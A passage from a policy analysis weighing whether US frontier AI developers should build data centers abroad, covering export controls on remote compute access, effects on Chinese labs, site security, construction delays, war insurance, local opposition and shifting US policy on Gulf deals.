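The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, equal to 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. A data center needs authorization if it changes how it uses them and starts providing restricted access, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

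Operators already providing such access have until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission, and BIS will decide case by case. Chinese companies therefore have some warning, while a developer would have none before a missile strike. But BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already banned these arrangements, so an operator that relied on the earlier uncertainty can't be sure its past business was legal.

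Moonshot appears to be among the most exposed companies. It rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. The person said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from about six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. The person estimated that its next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

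Moonshot's release dates support the first half of that claim: K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The forecast is much weaker evidence. It comes from one unnamed person describing a company's internal expectation, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. It also assumes a complete loss of access, which has not yet happened, and BIS could still grant licenses. American companies' defenses against distillation have also slowed Moonshot's work, so a delay to K4 would not isolate the effect of lost compute.

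If the forecast is right and the whole delay comes from compute, Moonshot's research would run at half its planned speed and lose six months of progress for each year without replacement capacity. Under the formula, this implies that half of Moonshot's development compute is overseas if *a* is 1, or three-quarters if *a* is 0.5.

Replacing lost capacity looks difficult. Customers have waited up to six months for the large Chinese-made servers that can run frontier models. Moonshot's contracts to rent restricted Nvidia servers covered only 32 of them and valued each at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*.

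Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot has also looked in Europe for clusters of at least 8,000 chips. These would have protected it against a decision by a Southeast Asian government, but they offer little protection against the American rule, which applies worldwide and has a threshold less than a tenth of that size. Spreading work among several host countries does not help if one other government controls the chips they all depend on.

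The effect should be smaller on China as a whole than on Moonshot. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia and domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's processors, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

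Z.ai has nevertheless had its own delays. It planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the new rule could push the launch to early 2027 or later, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The person blamed the original delay partly on American defenses against distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects these defenses to affect smaller updates first, and the loss of compute to affect the large training runs behind major releases. Chan thinks that the gap with American models will widen in the near term, but that switching to domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

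### Whether a few months matter

People who think even a short lead matters usually expect AI to take over more of the research that improves it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes AI's growing contribution to its own development. He offers mathematics as a preview. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and after one upgrade they began to solve long-standing questions in rapid succession. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027".

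If AI models did AI research, the developer with the better model would also have the better researchers. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research and a rival gets an equivalent model three months later. By then, the leader has done work that would previously have taken six months, while the rival has done only three months' worth. The leader could use that extra progress to build an even better research model and extend its lead further.

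A loss of compute would also do more damage if AIs did most of the research. They would run on the same chips as their experiments, so a developer that lost 40% of its development compute might lose 40% of its researchers at the same time. The value of *a* would then be closer to 1 than it is when most researchers are human.

A lead can also give developers time to be careful. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise overtake them. By this reasoning, a developer that lost four months of its lead would have four months less to test a dangerous model before a rival built a similar one.

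Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian concludes that their implicit answer is always "the larger, the better", and that fear of losing a race leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress. If no lead is large enough, almost any loss of compute can be described as a strategic disadvantage, and the term stops being useful for deciding where to build.

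Another objection is that rivals catch up anyway. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as permanently catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of doing it falls sharply. If a company or an army will perform a task for many years, being able to do it three months sooner may matter less than being able to do it cheaply and widely. On this view, the United States should worry less about a delay to the next model than about whether businesses and governments adopt American systems, and data centers near foreign customers would encourage adoption.

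The two positions are compatible for most of today's uses. A three-month delay in a better office assistant would hardly change the balance of power between two countries. A delay is harder to dismiss in cybersecurity, because each month of lead gives the country with the better model more time to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before others can exploit them.

Automated AI research could make a difference of months decisive, but the evidence for this is still limited. OpenAI says automation explains only part of its recent acceleration. But a campus that opens in 2028 will operate through the years when Pachocki and others expect automation to matter most. A government that approves the site today has to consider how much harm a loss would do then, when both *a* and the value of a month could be higher.

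### What a border changes

Moving a site abroad doesn't directly change *a*, and it changes *s* only if the developer puts a different share of its compute there than it would have put at a single domestic site. Overseas and domestic sites differ in how likely they are to be lost, how long they take to replace and whether several fail together.

The chance of loss abroad depends partly on the host government and its enemies. In the example with *a* at 1, a 1% chance of loss per year would mean an expected delay of 0.06 months a year, or about two days. A 5% chance would mean 0.32 months, or almost ten days. In any given year, a developer would lose either no time or more than six months, so these averages can make the risk look trivial.

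Replacing a lost site can take longer abroad because the developer may have to start again somewhere else. After a fire at a site in Texas, the developer can repair the building, reuse the power connection and salvage any surviving chips. If a host government closes a site, all of these may be intact but out of reach. The delay would be considerably shorter if an allied host gave notice and let the developer remove its machines.

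Several sites failing together would do the most harm to a country's lead. In the earlier example, five American developers each kept a fifth of their development compute in one host country. If a fire destroyed one developer's site, that developer would fall 1.7 to 3.2 months behind, but the other four would carry on. If the host closed all five sites, and competition for replacement capacity extended *T* from 16 months to 24, each developer would lose 2.5 to 4.8 months, and no unaffected American company would be left to preserve the lead over China.

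## The weaknesses and costs of domestic sites

Building only at home would prevent foreign governments from closing a developer's sites, but it would not keep out spies and saboteurs. It could also leave developers waiting longer for power.

### Security at American sites

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) give an alarming account of security at American developers' data centers. They wrote it for Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security, after a year of research and more than 100 interviews with intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers, staff at leading AI companies, and data center designers and builders. In November 2024 they also toured a data center that housed AI clusters, joined by former special forces and intelligence personnel who looked for weaknesses.

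The visitors concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris removed the details of the attack from the published version, but one of their experts said that simple, cheap additions to the building would stop the least expensive forms of the attack.

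If the site held 40% of a developer's development compute, an outage of six to 12 months would set research back by 2.4 to 4.8 months if *a* is 1, or 1.4 to 2.7 months if *a* is 0.5. The losses from a 12-month outage are about three-quarters of those in the earlier example of an overseas site. With a domestic site, though, the developer would keep the building and most of its chips.

The evidence is limited because Harris and Harris describe a visit to one data center, most of their sources are anonymous, and nobody carried out the attack to test the estimate. There appears to be no detailed public rebuttal, but the redactions leave outsiders little to check. Harris and Harris also argue that the government should prepare for a secure national project to build superintelligence, so the weaknesses they found support a policy they favor.

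Harris and Harris's broadest claim is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They support it with insiders' opinions and with known cases, such as the Google engineer who stole trade secrets and a Chinese hacking group that targeted OpenAI employees. These cases show that China tries to penetrate AI companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has penetrated all of them. Harris and Harris blamed the weak security on executives underestimating foreign spies, but one former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives understood the danger and didn't care, because falling behind in the race would hurt them more than a breach would.

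In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its defenses were insufficient against advanced state hackers, which is better evidence of the general problem. But the admission provides little evidence about guards, fences and transformers, and the evidence of weaknesses there still comes largely from the Gladstone study.

### Foreign parts and long waits

Data centers in the United States can still depend on foreign-made equipment. According to Harris and Harris, the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could give saboteurs a way in. They also say that someone has installed hidden electronics in Chinese-made transformers, but their linked source is a story by the television network CBN.

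Servers have a similar weakness. Each contains a small chip, called a baseboard management controller, that monitors the machine and keeps running when the main server is off. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of these chips, so a spy who compromised this one supplier could reach servers in many countries. Harris and Harris recommend an American alternative, but expect moving the wider supply chain to the United States or its allies to take years.

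A campus in Abu Dhabi would use much of the same equipment as a domestic one, so foreign parts are a reason to inspect hardware at every site, not to build abroad.

Transformer shortages are a more immediate problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America waited one year for a large transformer before the COVID-19 pandemic and now wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the only American company that makes the steel they need can't produce enough for the domestic market.

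Gas turbines are also scarce. Analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large ones took two to three years or more to arrive. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites waits of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model.

These waits delay new sites and lengthen *T*, the time a developer needs to recover from an attack or accident. A developer with no spare transformer could have a building full of working chips and no way to power them. The government could move an important site to the front of the queue, but another customer would then wait longer.

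### What home soil adds

At a domestic site, the developer, the police who arrest spies and the agencies that can help vet its staff all answer to the same government. No foreign official has the authority to inspect the site, ration its electricity or order the developer to disclose its data.

The United States has not made full use of these advantages. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government knew little about what happened inside AI companies and wasn't even permitted to talk to their staff. American agencies don't spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies have no such restriction, so Harris and Harris thought that China might at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did. They were writing in April 2025, and the government may know more now.

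Security rules are also weak. Harris and Harris found that most requirements came from contracts between data center operators and their customers, so each company chose how much risk to accept. IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found that no standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares widely used standards with the threat from foreign states and skilled insiders, which it considers realistic for these sites.

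Developers now have more guidance, including RAND's list of controls for its third security level and the draft standard for the fifth, both of which are voluntary. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, because weaknesses in shared equipment and software affect many companies and no company can fix them alone. The American Security Project proposes a permanent body to coordinate how federal agencies assess threats and respond to emergencies.

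Distance and American air defense protect domestic sites from most of the weapons Iran used in the Gulf, but are less useful against a small drone launched from a nearby field. There appears to be no publicly known drone attack on an American frontier data center, but the sites are as large and as easy to find as those in the Gulf. A domestic attacker might also have no connection to a foreign state. AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate* relays a WIRED report that the Department of Homeland Security has flagged an emerging threat from anti-technology activists.

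A determined American government could correct many of these weaknesses by law and enforce its rules at every site in the country without a host government's cooperation.

### How long a data center takes to build

The main drawback of building data centers domestically is the time it takes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. They also estimated each country's time to power, the number of months from project approval to the first running chips.

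| Country | Time to power |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

In most of the other five countries (Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India), the wait is between two and three years. That period starts only after the developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, so the full wait is longer everywhere. Reaching full capacity takes about another year.

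The American figure is the average of 18 months, for a developer that runs gas turbines on the site until a grid connection is ready, and 30 months, for one that waits for the grid. The averages among 20 American projects in Epoch AI's data were 13 and 25 months, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each because equipment is scarcer now and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects.

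They have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate and less in the others. The Emirati figure relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis of Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. Epoch AI projects that the project's first chips will start running in December 2026, 19 months after the partners announced it in May 2025. A single project with strong government support is weak evidence for a national average, and the two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is well within the margin of error.

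The gap within the United States is much larger. Amazon brought almost 500 MW online at New Carlisle, Indiana, within 18 months. Texas officials approved the on-site gas turbines in Abilene 11 days after the application. By contrast, a new data center in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The 24-month average assumes a state with favorable rules, such as Texas, and would be too low for a state like Massachusetts.

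### What a delay costs

The model adds up a data center's income and costs over 12 years, plus the business's estimated value at the end, and discounts future money at about 6% a year. For a 100 MW site in the United States, the total is roughly $10 billion. A one-year delay reduces it by $543 million, compared with $338 million for losing typical state tax breaks and $172 million for a 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan.

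Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting, because the developer still earns most of the money, only later. At a 6% discount rate, starting a $10 billion business a year late, with nothing else changed, reduces its present value by about $570 million, which is close to the model's result.

In the default case, the UAE ranks first of the ten countries, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States, which comes second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would rise to first.

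The UAE's advantage over the United States is mostly speed. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which also considers a 100 MW site, finds that total costs in the two countries are similar. Construction is more expensive in the United States, but energy is cheaper and the climate makes cooling easier. GovAI suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, other business opportunities or a wish to protect themselves against delays at home. Its comparison leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection.

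A 100 MW site is too small for frontier training today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances of a gigawatt site are similar to those of a 100 MW site, because the cost of chips, servers and most construction grows in proportion to size. Their argument is reasonable for costs but doubtful for construction times. They acknowledge that running a gigawatt campus on gas turbines would be difficult, and a grid operator may need years to supply that much power in one place.

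The model also uses the market price of computing time, about $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip, even if a developer uses the chips for its own research. A developer racing to finish a frontier AI model might lose far more from a year's delay than it could have earned by renting out the chips.

### War and insurance

The default ranking does not account for the war with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider two scenarios for the UAE, though they warn that little good data exists on the war's effects.

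| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a share of capital cost per year | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

On a $10 billion American site, the differences come to $170 million and $780 million. The prolonged war would put the UAE in sixth place. Even the short war would remove its advantage over the United States.

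On a $30 billion cluster, insurance at these rates would cost $150 million to $300 million a year. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to 5% of the amount insured. At that rate, insuring the whole cluster would cost $1.5 billion a year, which over five years would add up to a quarter of the cluster's price.

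The 5% rate was an early wartime price and may not last. An owner could insure only part of the site, and some may have to, because insurers also reduced the amount they would cover and many ordinary commercial policies exclude war. The model's lower rates are plausible for a region that has calmed down. If premiums stayed near 5%, the UAE would do considerably worse than in either scenario.

### Local opposition

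American developers face a different kind of uncertainty, as voters in towns and counties across the country have turned against data centers, partly because they expect higher electricity bills. A report by Virginia's legislature, cited by Newkirk and colleagues, found that new data center infrastructure could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

By November 13, 2026, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers that year, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Most of the votes took place on November 3, the day of the midterm elections, though counts for that day vary by source from just under 40 to about 46. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that 77% of voters sided against data centers even though, according to an opposition group, the industry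 and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) attributes 21 of the restrictions to cities in Ohio, which has more than 250 data centers. Some measures ban data centers outright, while others pause construction or limit a site's size. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

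The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a large data center was already under construction. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned for it, and one council member warned that the town could otherwise lose the tax revenue.

National polls are consistent with the votes. In August, a Heatmap survey found that 75% of Americans opposed data center development in their communities. A Quinnipiac University poll in September put opposition to a new local data center at 72%, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The Pew Research Center asked a milder question and found that six in ten adults would be uncomfortable with one in their area. People often object to a project nearby but accept it elsewhere, so these figures don't imply equal support for a national ban.

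So far the opposition has delayed little construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, while developers expect to bring 38 GW online by 2027. Developers can usually find another town, and many of the largest sites already have their permits. But the bans may have discouraged unannounced projects, which a count of delays would miss.

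State governments could do more damage. Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop data center construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium until the state writes more thorough rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use Texas as their example of a state where developers can build quickly, so a long moratorium there would undermine their estimate for the whole country. Hinojosa's proposal is not yet law, however, and other states might welcome the projects.

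Opposition can also change what developers build. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects face delays. A developer could use such sites for experiments or research inference, but it would need more than 30 of them to match one gigawatt campus. Each site would need its own guards and protection against theft.

### A warning from 2025

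In January 2025, before the Gulf agreements, RAND forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW of power by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. It warned that if the United States couldn't supply enough, American companies might have to move AI infrastructure abroad, which could weaken the country's advantage and make theft more likely. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought that most training might have to take place outside the United States unless the country added power faster, and it cited Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 as a sign that companies were already looking abroad.

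RAND's figure of 327 GW for 2030 now looks too high. Companies' disclosed expansion plans would bring global AI capacity to 48.5 GW by then, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). Companies will surely announce more projects before 2030, but they would have to add almost six times as much again to reach RAND's figure. Epoch AI forecasts a little over 100 GW worldwide. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI expected US AI capacity to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to possibly more than 50 GW in 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

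The power shortage was real and helped make the Gulf attractive, but it has not pushed frontier development out of the United States. The five largest sites in use are all American, and no American lab is known to have trained a frontier model abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* made a similar prediction in April 2025, that the United States would keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least six more years despite the lack of power.

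Developers avoided many of the delays by generating their own electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that developers expect to use on-site power at about 30% of planned American data centers. SpaceXAI's first Colossus site, for example, used about 460 MW of gas turbines. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, and gas turbines pollute the air nearby, which gives residents another reason to object.

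Solar power could reduce the dependence on turbines. Newkirk and colleagues modeled sites across the continental United States with four power sources: a grid connection, gas turbines, and two kinds of solar and battery system. They added the value of computing time lost during construction to the cost of each option. With that included, a solar system that supplies direct current to the chips, without first converting it to alternating current, was the cheapest option in 85% of locations. It was still the cheapest in 55% if developers could get gas turbines sooner. The approach needs a lot of land, and nobody has yet tried it on a gigawatt campus.

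Existing grid connections could also carry more power. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate another 110 GW of data centers if operators used less power during the 1% of the time when demand on the grid is highest. This would be difficult for sites that serve models to users, but a developer could pause experiments or slow a training run for a few hours.

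RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) considers 22 American sites, 17 of which belong to the Department of Energy. Most had moderate potential. The highest ranked included Pantex in Texas, where the United States assembles nuclear weapons, and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes parts for them. A frontier developer at either site would have neighbors with long experience guarding secrets from foreign states, and could reuse some of the power infrastructure.

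### How much delay is worth how much risk

A delay at home and the loss of a site abroad have the same immediate effect on research, because in both cases the developer lacks compute that it planned to use. If a domestic site opens *D* months late, the delay to research is *D* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*a*). If an overseas site has a probability *p* of being lost and takes *T* months to replace, the expected delay is *p* × *T* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*a*). The two are equal when:

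*p* = *D* / *T*

The share of compute and the value of *a* cancel out. *p* is the extra chance of losing the overseas site during its life, compared with a domestic one. The table uses the earlier replacement time of 16 months. Its last column makes the same comparison in money, with the model's cost of delay multiplied by ten for a gigawatt site and an assumed cost of $30 billion to replace a lost site.

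| Delay avoided by building abroad | Extra risk of loss that cancels the benefit, in research time | In money |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 6% |
| 6 months | 38% | 12% |
| 1 year | 75% | 18% |
| 18 months | No risk is high enough | 29% |

The acceptable risk is much lower in the money column because the owner has to buy a new data center as well as wait for it. A developer that rents its site might care mainly about research time, while the landlord and its insurers would care about the money, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same campus.

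Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the UAE a two-month advantage. Measured in research time, that would justify an extra risk of 12.5%, or about 2.6% a year over five years. After Iran's attacks on the region, many people would put the risk higher. If building at home took a year longer, the same calculation would favor the Gulf even with a substantial chance of war.

The risk of theft weakens the case for the overseas site. Suppose a rival is five months behind and stealing a model would close the whole gap. For a site with 40% of a developer's compute, opening two months sooner saves 0.8 months of research with *a* at 1, or about 0.45 months with *a* at 0.5. An extra 9% to 16% chance of theft would cancel that gain. An extra 54% to 96% chance would cancel the gain from a full year's head start.

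These results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. No government has ever seized a frontier development site, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens. The figure for the UAE's time to power is based largely on one unfinished project. Brookings has not yet estimated the risks, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure the cost of a delay to an investor but not its effect on a country's lead.

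Insurance premiums are the closest thing to a market price for the risk. A premium of 1% a year suggests that insurers expect to pay out less than that on average. But a war policy covers damage to buildings and equipment, not the theft of a model, a concession to the host government or the cost of sending American forces to defend the site.

When a domestic site is delayed, the developer bears the loss, but much of the harm from a theft or a host country's political leverage would fall on the developer's home country. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore accept more foreign risk than its government would. The government can make the opposite mistake if it blocks an overseas site without considering how the delay would hurt its developers.

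A long delay at home would not by itself make the Gulf the best choice. In the scenario where American projects take another year, Finland and Canada also overtake the United States, and neither has recently come under attack. If the war in the Gulf dragged on, a developer could build faster in either country than at home, with less risk of losing the site than in the Gulf.

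## Rules and safeguards for building abroad

A company may accept more foreign risk than is good for its home country, so the home government needs a way to limit what it builds overseas. The United States has changed its approach three times since January 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

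Under the rule, a company could get a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half their chips in the United States. A company that placed the full 25% outside the group would have had to spread those chips over at least four countries.

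These limits would have reduced the harm from a host country closing its data centers. In the earlier example, five American developers each kept 20% of their development compute in one country, and a closure set them back by 2.5 to 4.8 months. If each had kept 7% there, the delay would have been 0.9 to 1.7 months.

The 7% limit would also have made it hard for an American operator to fill a site like Stargate UAE. To stay within it, an operator would have needed computing power worldwide equal to about 3.6 million H100s to run the first 200 MW, and about 29 million to run the full gigawatt. A foreign company such as G42 could have applied for a different authorization, with a separate limit for each country.

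However, the limits applied to the company that installed the chips, and most frontier developers rent theirs. A cloud company could have stayed under the 7% limit in a country while renting all its chips there to a single developer, which might have done most of its research in that country.

The rule was less strict about model weights. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but companies from the United States and certain allies could move them to any country not under an American arms embargo. An American developer could have taken its best model to Abu Dhabi without a license if it met new security conditions for storing the weights.

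The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It also promised a replacement and said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, as described in the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

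The regulations still contain part of the old system. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a later rule, confirms that advanced chips formally need a license to go anywhere in the world. BIS enforces this requirement only for certain destinations and for companies that are headquartered or have a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China.

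### Approving companies in the Gulf

Trump announced the Gulf agreements the same month. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a CNAS report, describes an American commitment to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That many chips would fill a gigawatt of data center capacity every year, based on Reuters' estimate of about 100,000 chips per 200 MW for Stargate UAE. The Saudi deal consisted of more than $80 billion in investments agreed between companies. Two months after the announcements, the governments were still working out the security measures.

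Saudi Arabia's crown prince signed an AI memorandum at the White House that was meant to give his country access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. The next day, Elon Musk announced plans for a large xAI data center in Saudi Arabia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk plans Saudi data center as part of Trump strategy*.

In July 2026 BIS made it much easier to send chips to the UAE. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a license. So can Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. The exemption doesn't extend to Emirati state-owned companies or government contractors. Anthropic isn't on the list, but any company can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security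 adviser.

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same exemption until April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company would involve. The change could give American courts and regulators more power over G42, but its buildings would still be in the UAE, and Sheikh Tahnoun might still control the company.

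BIS now approves companies rather than individual shipments. Licensing each shipment would let it set conditions for a particular site or use. The new exemption does not limit the number of chips, set a security standard for the buildings, or distinguish between developing models and serving them. Other American restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, and the two governments may have agreed on security terms elsewhere.

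BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its investments there and its system for controlling sensitive exports. These are good reasons to expect that fewer chips will end up in China. They offer less assurance about the theft of model weights, and almost none about the host's bargaining power.

### Trump's threat to tax overseas sites

On November 20, 2026, four months after the UAE rule, Trump told reporters that the United States would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries, then said they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed data center in Finland and admitted he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and also wanted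 the construction for the United States. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* quotes him urging American towns to demand money from developers rather than turn them away.

Trump can't create a tax alone because the Constitution gives that power to Congress (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Congress can delegate some of this power by law, but Trump named no law that would cover this case. A tariff would be a poor fit because tariffs generally apply to imports, and a data center in Finland is not one. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that one emergency-powers law does not authorize the president to impose tariffs (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*). A ban on building abroad would need its own legal basis.

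Export controls look more practical. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the government regulate chip exports, and BIS could take companies off the UAE list or start enforcing the worldwide license requirement in Finland and Canada. Either step could keep new American chips out of overseas sites without a vote in Congress, although it would reverse the administration's policy.

Congress may tax data centers for reasons other than security. Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has drafted a tax on revenue from data center services. The law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) attributes the proposal's momentum to the cost of living, local opposition and the government's need for revenue. If such a tax applied only to domestic sites, it would give companies another reason to build abroad.

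No formal proposal appears to have followed Trump's remarks by early December. Two days after the remarks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not discussed the plan with the president, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Bessent thought Trump was worried about moving too much technology offshore, as had happened with chip manufacturing. Canadian officials were waiting to see what happened. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all have multibillion-dollar projects in Canada, Riehl reports in *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada*.

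Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was open to discussing whether the most advanced training should stay in the United States. But he said that cloud services have to be near their customers and that nobody could "support Helsinki from New Jersey", according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. Smith has a commercial interest in this distinction, since Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in India by 2029, but the distinction matches the technical difference between training and serving.

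### Where frontier sites should go

Trump's threat did not distinguish between Finland and the UAE, or between a server for streaming video and a frontier cluster. A narrower policy would keep only frontier development at home. Foreign governments would then have no power over it, and customers would hardly notice. The main drawback would be the wait for electricity. A bill that the Senate passed the day before Trump spoke would shorten that wait by speeding up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but it still has to pass the House.

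Egan would also trust America's closest allies, particularly Australia and the United Kingdom, with frontier training. These allies could help if American developers ran short of power. Other partners, including the Gulf states, would get less powerful computing systems and better access to finished AI applications, so they would have less reason to want their own frontier clusters.

A policy like this needs a definition of "frontier" that changes over time. Egan cites research that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a site with an eighth of the compute needed for a frontier run today could train an equally capable model in two years. The best models will be better by then, so the limit would have to rise with them. It would eventually ban ordinary work if it stayed fixed, but setting it too high might allow a Gulf site to catch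 up.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment recommend spreading data centers across more democracies so that a few other countries don't gain leverage over the world's compute. The main difficulty is speed, since they themselves estimate that sites in Britain and Germany take at least a year longer to start up than sites in the UAE. Democracies also use their legal powers over foreign companies, as Britain did with Apple.

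Soliman would also build widely in the Gulf to keep its governments from turning to China. Egan agrees that countries gain influence by providing compute to others. But this argument supports selling chips and serving models in the Gulf much more than it supports doing research there. A hospital in Riyadh that uses an American model gets the same service whether the developer trained it in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The argument would justify moving research to the Gulf only if a host demanded it in return for energy or investment.

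Sudden changes in American policy could also push partners away. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, said the unpredictability was both a risk and an opportunity for the region. The UAE has tried to make itself a more trusted host. In November 2026 it was one of nine American partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

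Brookings would decide on locations according to the work, the host country and the operator, rather than choosing one group of countries in advance. That could mean keeping unreleased models in the United States, running some experiments in Canada and serving customers from the UAE.

A rule about which workloads a site may run is the most flexible position and probably the hardest to enforce, because operators can switch chips between development and serving. Unless the US government can find out what a site is doing, it has to trust the company to comply.

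### Safeguards inside the data center

Using an American operator reduces the risk of theft and tampering by contractors and neighbors. It gives much less protection against the host government, because the operator's local subsidiary still has to obey local law. For example, the Dutch government was able to intervene in Nexperia even though its owner was Chinese.

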